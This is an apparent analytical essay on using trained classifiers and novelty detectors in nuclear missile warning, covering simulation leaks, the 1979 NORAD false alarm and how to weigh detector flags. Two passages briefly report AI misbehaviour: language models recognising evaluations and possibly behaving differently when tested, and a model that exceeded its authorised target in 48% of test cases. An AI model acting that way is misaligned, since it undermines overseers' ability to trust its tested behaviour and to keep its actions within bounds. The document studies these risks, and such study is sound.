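One careful simulation of an attack contains one guess about the enemy's plan, and domain randomisation replaces that guess with many. Engineers set a range for each condition that might vary, and the simulator picks a random value from each range for every training example. One simulated raid might have 40 missiles launched from submarines under thick cloud, with one radar out of action. The next might have 900 launched from silos on a clear night.

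The method comes from robotics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network on simulated pictures of objects with random, unrealistic textures. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The idea is that if the training pictures vary enough, even in strange ways, the network will handle real ones as just another variation. Westlake and colleagues did something similar when they randomly altered the brightness of their ship photographs.

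This works on a nuclear attack only if the real attack falls within the ranges the engineers chose. Suppose ten conditions matter, and each has an independent 95% chance of falling within its range. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Wider ranges would help, but the detector would also accept more inputs unrelated to an attack. If the training data include raids of 900 missiles, a corrupted message that reports 900 missiles is no longer unusual.

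Simulating random combinations of conditions is a further weakness, because an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. It might destroy a radar and then send its missiles through the gap in coverage a few minutes later. A simulator that picks radar failures and missile routes separately would rarely produce that combination, even though it can produce each part.

### Training the detector on sample novelties

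Outlier exposure changes the novelty detector's training instead. Engineers collect sample novelties, such as corrupted messages or images from failing sensors, and train the network to be unsure about them. If the network has K labels and gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_K, a common penalty for each outlier is

penalty = −(1 ÷ K) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)

The penalty for an outlier is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability. With four labels, the penalty is 3.46 if the network gives one label 97% and the others 1% each, and 1.39 if it gives each label 25%. Training combines this penalty with the usual one for wrong answers on ordinary examples. After training, the highest probability the network gives any label should be low for outliers, so the detector can flag them.

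Engineers who use this method assume that the real surprise will resemble their samples more than it resembles ordinary data. That assumption can easily be wrong, as Li and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

Designers of a warning classifier also have to decide how to use simulated attacks in training. If they label the simulations "attack", the out-of-distribution detector is less likely to flag a real attack that resembles them. If they use the simulations as examples of outliers, the detector is more likely to flag such an attack. If the classifier abstains on flagged inputs, the second choice would limit further how many real attacks it could report.

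It would make more sense to use simulated attacks as labelled examples and only things like broken sensors and garbled data as outliers. A detector trained to flag simulated attacks would be a second attack classifier, and presenting its output as a warning that the first classifier is unreliable would be misleading.

### The cost of a realistic simulation

Suppose engineers make simulated attacks match real ones in every feature the model uses. The classifier then recognises a real attack, and the detector doesn't flag it. But both programs respond the same way to a simulated attack, so if exercise data leaks into the live system, the crew gets the verdict "attack" with no flag.

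In terms of odds,

odds of attack over leak = [p(x | attack) ÷ p(x | leak)] × odds before seeing x

If the two sources produce identical inputs, the fraction is 1 and the input doesn't change the odds. Smith reports in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that a unit at Cheyenne Mountain sets up about 150 test and exercise configurations a year. Suppose, for illustration, that all of them include a large simulated raid and that one in 10,000 leaks onto the live screens. That would be 0.015 leaks a year. If the chance of a real attack is 0.001 a year, a raid on the live screens is 15 times as likely to be a leak as an attack. The odds would remain 15 to 1 even if the classifier reported "attack" with 99.9% confidence.

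If real and simulated attacks look different to the model, the original problem returns. The detector may flag a real attack as novel, warning the crew not to trust the model's verdict, but it will still pass a leaked simulation without a warning because the model trained on simulations.

A separate program might spot small signs of the simulator that the classifier ignores, but engineers who want realistic training data try to remove those signs.

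### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

NORAD had this problem decades ago with human crews and no trained classifier. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern unmistakably matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

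National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. This corrects early press reports, which blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge, told the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact fault in the device involved, a message generator and recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

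The best account of how officers recognized the false alarm is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom forwarded with a cover note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. Within about a minute, officers at NORAD and two other command posts noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the warning satellites were also working and showed no launches.

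Officers could make this comparison because some sensor data reached the other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers, and the test data had entered only one of the two paths. Brown also mentions other anomalies, so the simulated attack itself may have looked odd, but all his examples are disagreements between the display and the sensors.

An emergency conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD stated that no attack was under way, perhaps because it counts to a later step. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the President's airborne command post had taken off without him aboard.

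In Smith's more dramatic account, the military notified the President, the United States began to ready its nuclear forces and the Soviet Union responded. Brown contradicted part of this in his memo to Carter, writing that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, so his version is probably more reliable.

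A false alarm seven months later was much easier to recognise from its content. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

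A novelty detector might well have flagged the random twos. It probably would not have flagged the 1979 data if engineers had trained it on simulated attacks and placed it after the point where the test data entered. A detector that also compared the display with the raw sensor data would have been more likely to flag the 1979 data, because it could have detected the mismatch that the officers noticed.

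### Recording where data came from

After the 1979 alarm, NORAD banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. It then moved software testing to a separate building in Colorado Springs. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the new facility cost $16 million and worked like the system in Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the false alarm but was refused for lack of funds. After June 1980, NORAD also gave its line checks a different format from its warnings.

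These changes made it harder for test data to reach the live system, or easier for the crew to know where data came from, but none of them made simulated attacks look less realistic.

Two further leaks in March 1980 tested the early safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real and passed it to NORAD. The next day, during a test with a satellite ground station in Australia, an operator set a switch incorrectly and sent test data labelled as real. The planners had notified everyone 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in the command centre and opened a shared voice line, so the crews recognised the mistake at once despite the wrong label.

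NORAD also set up the unit that Smith describes, now called the Test Control Flight, to keep test and real data apart. The unit still uses a voice conference so that everyone knows what the others are doing. Smith writes that no incident has occurred in any test it has overseen since 1980. In 1985 GAO said the warning system still had false events, but these may have had causes other than testing.

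A cryptographic tag could record the origin of data automatically. It would work like this:

1. Each live sensor holds a secret key that no simulator has.
2. For every batch of data, the sensor computes tag = F(key, data, time, sensor identity), where F is a function that nobody can feasibly imitate without the key.
3. The warning centre uses its own copy of the key to check the tag.
4. Data with a valid tag go to the live display. Simulated data have a different tag and go only to exercise displays. If a tag is missing or wrong, the system alerts the crew.

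Two identical images can have different tags, so the tags separate a real attack from a simulated one even when no classifier could. Including the time also stops an old recording from passing as a new event.

But the tag has to be added before the point where test data can enter. In the leak of 5 March 1980, the radar's own computer treated the simulated target as real, so a tag added to the computer's output would have marked the false target as genuine. A ground station that tagged everything it sent could cause the same error.

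A valid tag also proves only that the data came from the sensor. The sensor may have detected a forest fire that the software misclassified as a missile. A missing tag doesn't prove that the data came from an exercise, because damaged equipment or disturbed radio links could corrupt tags during a real attack. A system that automatically discarded untagged data would give the attacker another way to suppress the warning.

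### When a real event might be an exercise

On 11 September 2001, air defence staff had to check whether a report of a real attack was part of an exercise. NORAD was in the middle of an exercise called Vigilant Guardian when Boston air traffic control phoned NORAD's north-eastern sector about a hijacked airliner. Jeremy Powell, on duty there, asked, "Is this real world or exercise?" Boston told him it was not an exercise.

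A former 9/11 Commission staff member recounts the exchange in *9-11*. The article says that sector staff dismissed the possibility of an exercise within seconds, and that the exercises under way that day did not interfere with NORAD's real mission.

Powell sensibly asked the source instead of trying to judge from the content, since a scripted hijacking report could sound just like a real one. The sector also had a spoken label for exercise traffic, the call sign "Absence", which it used during Vigilant Guardian, according to another article in the series, also called *9-11*. In a recording from the day before the attacks, an officer starts to say "Huntress", apparently the usual call sign, and corrects himself. A spoken label is easy to get wrong, which is one reason to prefer a tag that doesn't rely on memory.

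A nuclear warning crew might find it harder to settle whether an attack is real. In their War on the Rocks article on surprise attacks, Nuño and Standley expect any operator, however well trained, to ask that question. They have seen strict training rules blur the difference between training and reality, and they suggest that crews might think first about their rest requirements even in a real nuclear emergency. Warning crews had dealt well with false data, but in 1980 Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether those crews could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of it.

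More realistic exercises could make this confusion worse if crews have no reliable way to check where a warning comes from. A crew that knows simulated attacks look exactly like real ones, and have leaked into live warning systems before, has good reason to doubt a warning of a real attack.

### Learning the marks of simulation

A classifier can also score well in testing because it has learned to recognise the simulator. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no real connection with the label.

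*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical example. Networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals' data than in others', so a network could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. Performance often dropped on X-rays from a new hospital.

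A warning classifier could have a much stronger shortcut. Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 recordings of ordinary activity and 10,000 simulated attacks. The simulated images might have noise that is slightly too regular, or no dead pixels. A rule that labels every image with these marks as an attack gets all 20,000 examples right. Training therefore favours it over a rule based on the number of launches, which might get 19,500 right because some simulated attacks are small and some recorded salvos are large.

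The usual test wouldn't reveal that the model relies on marks of simulation, because the simulated attacks in the test set have the same marks. In use, the model would classify a leaked simulation as "attack" and a real attack, which lacks those marks, as "no attack". The detector might also miss the real attack if it used the same features.

Domain randomisation can make the shortcut weaker or stronger. If engineers randomise the sensor noise in both ordinary and attack examples, the noise doesn't help predict the label, but if they randomise it only in the simulated attacks, unusual noise becomes a sign of an attack. Engineers should also keep data-source tags out of the classifier's input, because the model could learn that a simulator's tag means "attack".

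Large language models have a related problem, as some say during tests that they think they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Newer models may well be better at this. In both fields, good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use if the system can tell the two apart. But a language model can reason about being tested and change its behaviour as a result, whereas a warning classifier has no concept of a test and only learns a statistical link between the simulator's marks and the label "attack".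 Engineers can weaken that link by changing the training data.

The simplest way to keep a classifier from relying on a simulator's artifacts is to run ordinary events through the same simulator, so that the artifacts appear under every label. Engineers can then train a second model to tell recorded launches from simulated ones of the same kind. If it does better than chance on new examples, the simulator is still leaving artifacts that a classifier could use. Engineers can run this check on missile tests and conventional salvos, but not on a large intercontinental raid, because they have no recording of one.

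## Designs that rely less on having seen an attack

A simulator can only supply attacks that somebody has imagined. Engineers could instead limit trained models to tasks that don't require recognising an attack, or replace the narrow classifier with a model that can reason about unfamiliar situations.

### Dividing the task

A divided system would use trained models only for tasks for which recordings exist: detecting exhausts, linking them into tracks and identifying each missile's type. Ordinary equations would then be used to calculate a trajectory and an impact area from each track, a program would count the missiles, and people would judge what the launches meant.

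*Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar chain from a neighbouring field. Tom Reichardt's team at Sandia National Laboratories wanted to estimate a research reactor's power from low-frequency sound near its cooling towers. A trained model used the sound to estimate how many fans were running and how fast, with more than 96% success. Fan activity didn't directly correlate with the reactor's power, because cooling also depends on the weather. The team therefore added a physical model of the heat flows, and the power estimates became well calibrated. The trained model only had to recognise fans, which run all the time.

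In missile warning, the equations of motion would take the place of the heat-flow model. When the engines stop, the software needs the missile's speed v, its angle of climb γ and its distance r from the centre of the Earth. Ignoring the air and the Earth's rotation, the missile travels through an angle θ around the Earth before it falls back to the same height:

tan(θ ÷ 2) = Q sin γ cos γ ÷ (1 − Q cos² γ), where Q = v²r ÷ GM

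GM measures the pull of the Earth's gravity and is about 398,600 km³/s². A missile that stops burning 200 kilometres up, at 7 kilometres a second and climbing at 25 degrees, has a Q of about 0.81. It then travels about 85 degrees around the Earth, or 9,500 kilometres. A 1% higher speed would carry it about 380 kilometres further.

This formula isn't trained, so it needs no recordings of an attack. It assumes that the missile coasts, which a hypersonic glide vehicle would not do. If a missile released several warheads towards different targets, each warhead would also need a new calculation.

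### Two hundred missiles, stage by stage

Suppose an enemy launches 200 well-tested missiles from several silo fields within a few minutes, and 20 pairs rise so close together that each pair looks like one bright spot. The detection stage produces 180 tracks, 160 for single missiles and 20 for merged pairs, so the program counts 180 missiles instead of 200. A merged pair is about twice as bright as either missile alone, so the typing model may label it as a larger missile.

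Undercounting by 10% would hardly change anyone's view of a raid this large. It matters more in a small attack, because two missiles counted as one might be mistaken for a test.

Engineers can work on this problem without a recording of a raid. Borders and colleagues report that Abbas Jinia of the University of Michigan trained a system to separate overlapping pulses in a radiation detector, using examples he made by adding together recordings of single pulses. The system used six neural networks with separate jobs, such as telling single pulses from overlapping ones. The classifiers were all at least 99% accurate, yet the system recovered only 19% of the neutron pulses that would otherwise have been lost in the overlap. Missile tracks should be easier to separate because they last for minutes and usually drift apart, but the result is a warning that a chain of very accurate stages can recover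 little.

Too many tracks can also overload the software. Suppose it can update 100 tracks every ten seconds. Updating 180 tracks would then take 18 seconds. A missile that reaches 7 kilometres a second in three minutes gains about 39 metres per second every second. If the last update came eight seconds before burnout, the recorded speed would be about 0.3 kilometres a second too low, and the formula would put the impact about 1,500 kilometres short. Good software would extrapolate over the missing seconds. The real system's limits aren't public, but its engineers can find them by feeding in a thousand copies of recorded tracks, which requires no knowledge of an enemy's plan.

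Damaged sensors would leave fewer measurements of each missile, but knowing the physics of its motion can help compensate. In another project in the workshop report, researchers tried to track a radioactive source as it moved past six detectors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the real data, no more than one detector had a significant signal at any moment. The researchers then compared three models on a simulated journey. The simplest model produced a path that jumped around erratically. Adding a speed limit improved the path, and adding the positions of the roads made it match the true one. A coasting missile's path is much more tightly restricted than that of a van on a road, because the missile's motion is governed by gravity.

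All three models fitted the detector readings well, though, including the two that got the path wrong. A smooth trajectory on a warning display could likewise be based on very few measurements, so the crew would need to know how many sensors contributed to it.

The people at the end of the chain would receive 180 tracks with missile types, launch areas and impact areas. If the tracks were real and most of them led to North America, there would be little doubt that this was an attack. But simulated data like that of November 1979 could pass through every stage.

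A smaller raid would require much more judgment. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, received an alert of five incoming American missiles, a story Paul Scharre told in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Petrov thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite warning system was new and might not work properly, so he correctly reported a malfunction. He could not have gotten either reason from a perfect classifier of single tracks.

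A divided system also shows people how it reached its result. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that an operator who reads radar data decides whether a missile is there, while an algorithm that reads the data may report only whether an attack is under way. But people would not have time to use all the detail. The fictional Space Force sergeant in the article has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. With 180 tracks, he would have less than two-thirds of a second for each, so he would have to rely on a summary.

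### A separate flag for each stage

If a single novelty detector covered the whole system, the 200-missile raid would probably set it off, and the crew wouldn't know why. The exhausts might be unlike any known missile's, or the raid might simply be larger than any on record. A separate flag at each stage would distinguish these cases.

| Stage | What would cause a flag | Result for the 200-missile raid | What the crew could still use |
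|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Glare, dead pixels or missing data | No flag if the sensors are working | Everything |
| Missile type | An exhaust unlike the known types | Flags on the 20 merged tracks | The types of the other 160, and all the trajectories |
| Trajectory | Too few measurements, or a path that doesn't fit free fall | Flags on tracks with late updates | The other trajectories |
| Raid size | More missiles than in any recording | A flag on the count | The types, the trajectories, and the count as a rough minimum |

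The earlier system would report at most 1% of attacks if its detector flagged 99% of them, because each flag withheld the system's only verdict. In the divided system, the raid-size flag could be raised in every real attack without withholding any missile type or trajectory.

The same formula now applies to each stage separately. Suppose the typing stage flags 3% of the unmerged tracks in a real attack and correctly identifies 95% of the rest. It then gives the right type for 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%, of those 160 missiles. The system loses some detail about the attack but still reports it.

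Engineers could easily bring the cap back by accident. Suppose each track has a 1% chance of a false flag, and a master switch withholds the whole report if any track is flagged. If false flags are independent, the chance that 180 ordinary tracks all pass is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. The system would suppress about 84% of such reports even though nothing about the individual missiles was new.

Some flags have to carry over to later stages. If glare makes the position of a track doubtful, the trajectory computed from it is doubtful too. An unfamiliar missile type matters less, because the trajectory formula doesn't use the type. Falcone and colleagues worry that a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles would misclassify a new North Korean one. In a divided system, the crew might still get the right launch site and impact area even if the missile was misidentified.

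The flag on raid size is slightly odd, because the software counts 180 tracks as reliably as 18 unless it is overloaded. A more useful check would compare the number of tracks with the largest number engineers have tested the software on. The crew could then see whether the enemy had done something new or the software was working beyond its tested range.

Jinia's system had specific checks of this kind: two extra networks that looked for misclassified pulses, such as an overlapping pulse labelled as single. Checks like these are easier to test than a general novelty detector, because engineers can produce the mistake on purpose and measure how often the check catches it.

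Separate flags also make it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. At the CSIS debate, the moderator asked Mineiro whether you could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a decision that went wrong. "No. You would not," she said. With a log of each stage's output and flags, investigators could at least see where the error entered, though that wouldn't settle who was to blame.

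Stage-by-stage flags can still miss an impossible combination of individually normal readings. Suppose 180 normal-looking tracks rise from a country that has only 20 missiles. The typing and trajectory stages would raise no flag, and the raid-size flag would be the same as for a real attack. Engineers could add a rule that compares the number of tracks with estimates of each country's arsenal, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and the estimates may be wrong.

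### A general-purpose model instead of a classifier

Engineers could also replace the narrow classifier with a general-purpose large language model, trained on text, images and computer code. They would give it the tracks, the state of the sensors and perhaps intelligence reports, and ask what was happening, without limiting it to a fixed list of labels. Its training data would also include many texts about missile tests, nuclear strategy and past false alarms, so it would have learned about nuclear attacks even if the sensor data were new.

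In January 2025 Scharre called AI systems "terrible at adapting to novelty". That is still a reasonable worry about a narrow classifier, but it no longer holds up well as a claim about AI in general.

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on 3 September.

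The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

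ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions they needed. In the more generous harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. So in these games, at least one AI system can work out unfamiliar rules about as well as ordinary people can.

A player of ARC-AGI-3 can press a button, see what happens and correct a wrong guess, but a warning crew can't experiment on an incoming raid and may not learn whether its assessment was right until the missiles land. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. An attacker might well disguise a raid, whereas the games are not disguised as other games.

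The time available may matter too. In the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5% at the low one. In the other harness, it stayed above 96% at every setting, so a short deadline may not hurt performance much if the model runs in suitable software.

Even a score of 99.9% would be hard to translate into reliability, because it measures progress through games. A warning centre needs to know how often a model misses attacks and how often it reports attacks that aren't happening. If the model made only one error per thousand launches, which is a generous assumption, it would make six errors a year at the 6,000 annual launches General Whiting reported. Some of those might be false reports of an attack.

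General-purpose models can also fail in ways that a classifier can't. Someone who has read about Petrov will probably hesitate over an alert of five missiles, and a model trained on many retellings of his story might do the same. That hesitation would help in another false alarm but would be dangerous if an enemy really launched five. A model that can take actions could also exceed its instructions. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases. Astra never did, but this is the company's own result.

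### Testing without an attack

A model that needs no examples of attacks for training still needs them for testing. Scharre made this point with self-driving cars, which companies test on the same kind of roads where the cars will later operate. The cars have still had accidents along the way, and he didn't think nuclear command could tolerate accidents of that sort.

Engineers could test how often a general-purpose model raises false alarms, though not how well it detects a real attack, by running it in the background on live warning data for a year. This would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate in a normal year but a worse one for a crisis, when the inputs would change and false alarms would be most dangerous.

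They have no comparable way to measure missed attacks. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right about nuclear missile attacks every day since the first warning satellites went up. Falcone and colleagues share Scharre's fear that such a record would lead people to trust a system too much.

Simulated attacks can only partly fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one attack in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a miss. A simulator could generate that many in a reasonable time, but the result would apply only to simulated attacks. Past false alarms, such as those of 1979 and 1983, are poor test cases for a general-purpose model because the right answers appear throughout the public text it was trained on.

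General-purpose models may be more useful before an attack than during one. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, says much of AI's power lies in using it to develop an algorithm, not necessarily in having it do the job itself. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including separate programs to find routes and predict patrols' movements. A similar model could write code to separate overlapping tracks, or look for combinations of damage and launch timing that make the existing software fail. Engineers would then have months to check the code, and the model wouldn't have to run during an attack.

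### Where the unseen event ends up

One could object that dividing the task only moves the problem from the trained models to people. The models no longer need examples of an attack because people decide whether one is happening, but those people have never seen a nuclear missile attack either. They have trained on the same exercises and simulations as the models, and unlike software, they may be tired and frightened.

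That is largely true, but the question they face is smaller and better defined. In an undivided system, unfamiliar exhausts, overloaded software and the enemy's intentions could all affect a single verdict. In the divided one, people would start with a list of missiles and destinations, most of it produced by methods that engineers had tested on real launches. US doctrine already separates the two kinds of work to some extent. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists situation monitoring and decision-making as two of the five functions of nuclear command and control.

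People can also use evidence that no sensor supplies. They may know that a government has just moved its leaders into shelters, or that its ambassador has proposed talks. They can call another command post, or the country that appears to have launched. Scharre's case for human judgement relies heavily on this kind of context, and Mineiro agreed that AI was no replacement for it.

Context can also mislead people, as it did when headquarters dismissed the radar report before Pearl Harbor. Petrov's reasoning would have failed in the same way against an enemy that chose to start with five missiles. A general-purpose model could also use context if someone gave it access to diplomatic and intelligence reports. The stronger reason for leaving the judgement to people may be that they can look for a missing fact and be held accountable for the result, though neither helps much if they have only two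 minutes.

Scharre also doubted that people can take over whatever the machine can't do. A driver whose car has been steering itself at 70 miles an hour is unlikely to notice a problem and react in a split second. A crew that had accepted the software's summaries for years would be in a similar position during a real attack. Dividing the task between software and crew therefore works only if crews regularly practise making the final judgement themselves, including when some stages are flagged or missing.

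Falcone and colleagues would reduce the time pressure by changing the launch policy. The President could order a delayed retaliation that would go ahead even if he were killed or lost contact, but he could cancel it if the warning proved false. The decision could then wait until more sensors agreed or there was confirmation that weapons had landed. They acknowledge that an enemy might feed a convincing false signal into several systems, then cut communications before the President could cancel. But if the policy worked, neither a classifier nor a crew would have to recognise an unprecedented attack within minutes from its launches alone.

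## What a flag could tell an operator or commander

A crew that gets a flag during a suspicious launch could read it as "ignore the classifier" and go straight to the tracks. They could also read it as "something unusual is happening" and check the sensors or call another command post, or as "this may be an attack" and bring senior officers into an emergency conference.

Engineers pair a novelty detector with a warning classifier to flag doubtful verdicts. Taking a flag to mean "ignore the classifier" is slightly too strong, because the verdict on an unfamiliar input can still be right. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on a website about Russian nuclear forces, makes the more general point that people can't be certain an AI system's assessment is correct, because they don't normally know how it reaches its conclusions. A flag gives them a reason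 to doubt one particular verdict, but it doesn't help them work out whether that verdict is wrong.

A flag often does not mean that something unusual is happening. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the detector flags one input in a hundred even when nothing unusual happens all year. When something unusual does happen, it may be in a sensor or computer rather than in the sky.

The meaning of a flag can also change as people report it up the chain. The operator may know that the detector raises a couple of flags a week, but a commander two phone calls away hears that the AI has flagged a launch, which in everyday English sounds like a warning of danger.

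### How much a flag can change the odds

To treat a flag as evidence of an attack, a crew would need to know how much more often attacks cause flags than ordinary events do. As before, let d be the detection power against a real attack, and let a be the false-flag rate. Then

odds of attack after a flag = (d ÷ a) × odds before

The likelihood ratio, d ÷ a, is how many times more probable a flag is during an attack than otherwise. Since d can't exceed 1, a flag can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1 ÷ a. If a, the false-flag rate, is 1%, the limit is 100, even if the detector flags every attack.

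If the detector stays silent,

odds of attack after no flag = [(1 − d) ÷ (1 − a)] × odds before

Silence can therefore multiply the odds of an attack by at most 1 ÷ (1 − a), or about 1.01 at a false-flag rate of 1%, so it is never much reason to suspect one. Depending on d, it might be a strong reason to rule one out or no reason at all.

| Detection power | A flag multiplies the odds of attack by | No flag multiplies them by |
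|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 |

Engineers can calculate both upper limits because they can measure a on ordinary launches, but they can't measure d against a real attack, so they don't know which row of the table applies. A crew that assumes a detection power of 0.99 would conclude that the absence of a flag cuts the odds of an attack to about a hundredth of their previous value. If the true figure is 0.10, the absence of a flag cuts the odds by only 9%, and the crew would greatly underestimate them.

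The last row could apply to an attacker who has disguised a raid well enough to avoid every flag. A flag would then be evidence against that kind of attack. The absence of a flag also wouldn't prove that the data were genuine, since a detector trained on simulated attacks might not have flagged the simulated raid of 1979.

### An invented year of flags

Suppose a warning centre handles 10,000 ordinary events a year, its detector has a false-flag rate of 1% and a detection power of 99%, and the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. These numbers are invented, and the last is especially open to dispute.

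Ordinary events cause 10,000 × 0.01, or 100, flags a year. Attacks cause an average of 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099, flags a year, so about one flag in 100,000 comes from an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack (d = 1 instead of 0.99) would raise that fraction by only about 1%.

A lower false-flag rate would help much more. For half of all flags to come from attacks, ordinary events would have to cause flags about as rarely as attacks do, once in 1,000 years. That requires a false-flag rate of 1 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had that rate, engineers would need about 30 million ordinary events without a flag, which would take this warning centre 3,000 years.

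A crew that treated each flag as a possible attack would raise about two alarms a week, and nearly all of them would be false. The crew would probably stop taking flags seriously within a month or two.

### A flag and a verdict together

The classifier's verdict can add a lot to the flag. Suppose a flag together with the verdict "large raid" arises falsely once in ten years, and in 80% of real attacks. False alarms of this kind then happen 0.1 times a year and genuine ones 0.0008 times a year:

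0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1) ≈ 0.8%

In this example, a flag alone multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. A verdict of "large raid" multiplies them again by about 808, because it appears in some 81% of flagged attacks but only one in 1,000 flagged ordinary events. The verdict is therefore much stronger evidence than the flag. A crew that ignored the verdict because of the flag would discard most of the evidence the system could provide. Withholding the verdict under the abstention rule that caps the share of attacks the system can report would lose the same evidence.

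The 80% figure could come only from simulation. If the true figure were 20%, the chance of an attack would be about 0.2% instead of 0.8%. Even if every real attack produced this combination, the chance couldn't rise much above 1%, which limits how much an error in the 80% figure matters.

The false alarm rate is a bigger source of uncertainty, even though it comes from real data. If ten years of records contain one false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400 years to one in two years. The chance of an attack could then be anywhere from 0.14% to 24%. Rare combinations provide the most evidence, but engineers have few examples from which to estimate how rare they are.

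Requiring several signals to agree can also make a system miss real attacks. The War on the Rocks article on surprise attacks describes this problem in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. If the ground software waits until several sensors agree, it will miss some events that a single sensor caught, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". For example, if three independent sensors each detect 90% of attacks, 99.9% of attacks are detected by at least one sensor, but only 73% by all three. A warning centre would miss attacks in the same way if it acted only when it had a flag, a matching verdict and a radar track together.

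Crews can also count the same evidence more than once. If one raid sets off three flags and the crew treats them as independent, it will multiply the odds by 99 three times, or by almost a million in total. If all three flags have the same cause, the correct multiplier may still be about 99. A flag adds no evidence if an analyst has already examined every launch it was computed from. Flags are useful mainly because people don't have time to examine everything.

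### The same message in a crisis

A commander would revise the estimated chance of attack, 1 in 1,000 a year, as the news changed. Suppose a crisis raises it to 1% for the coming week. The invented warning centre would produce about two false flags that week, so a flag alone would mean an attack about 0.5% of the time. If false alarms that combine a flag with "large raid" still occur only once in ten years, that combination would mean an attack about 81% of the time, compared with 0.8% in a quiet year.

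The false alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis, though, because armies move, test and practise more, and damaged or overloaded sensors produce stranger data. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 81% would fall to about 29%. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the British think tank Chatham House, calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There is little data from nuclear crises, so nobody could say with much confidence whether the rate would double or rise a hundredfold.

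Engineers can't give a flag a fixed meaning in advance. They can report how often it appears in normal times, but someone else has to judge how likely an attack was before the flag appeared, and whether times are still normal.
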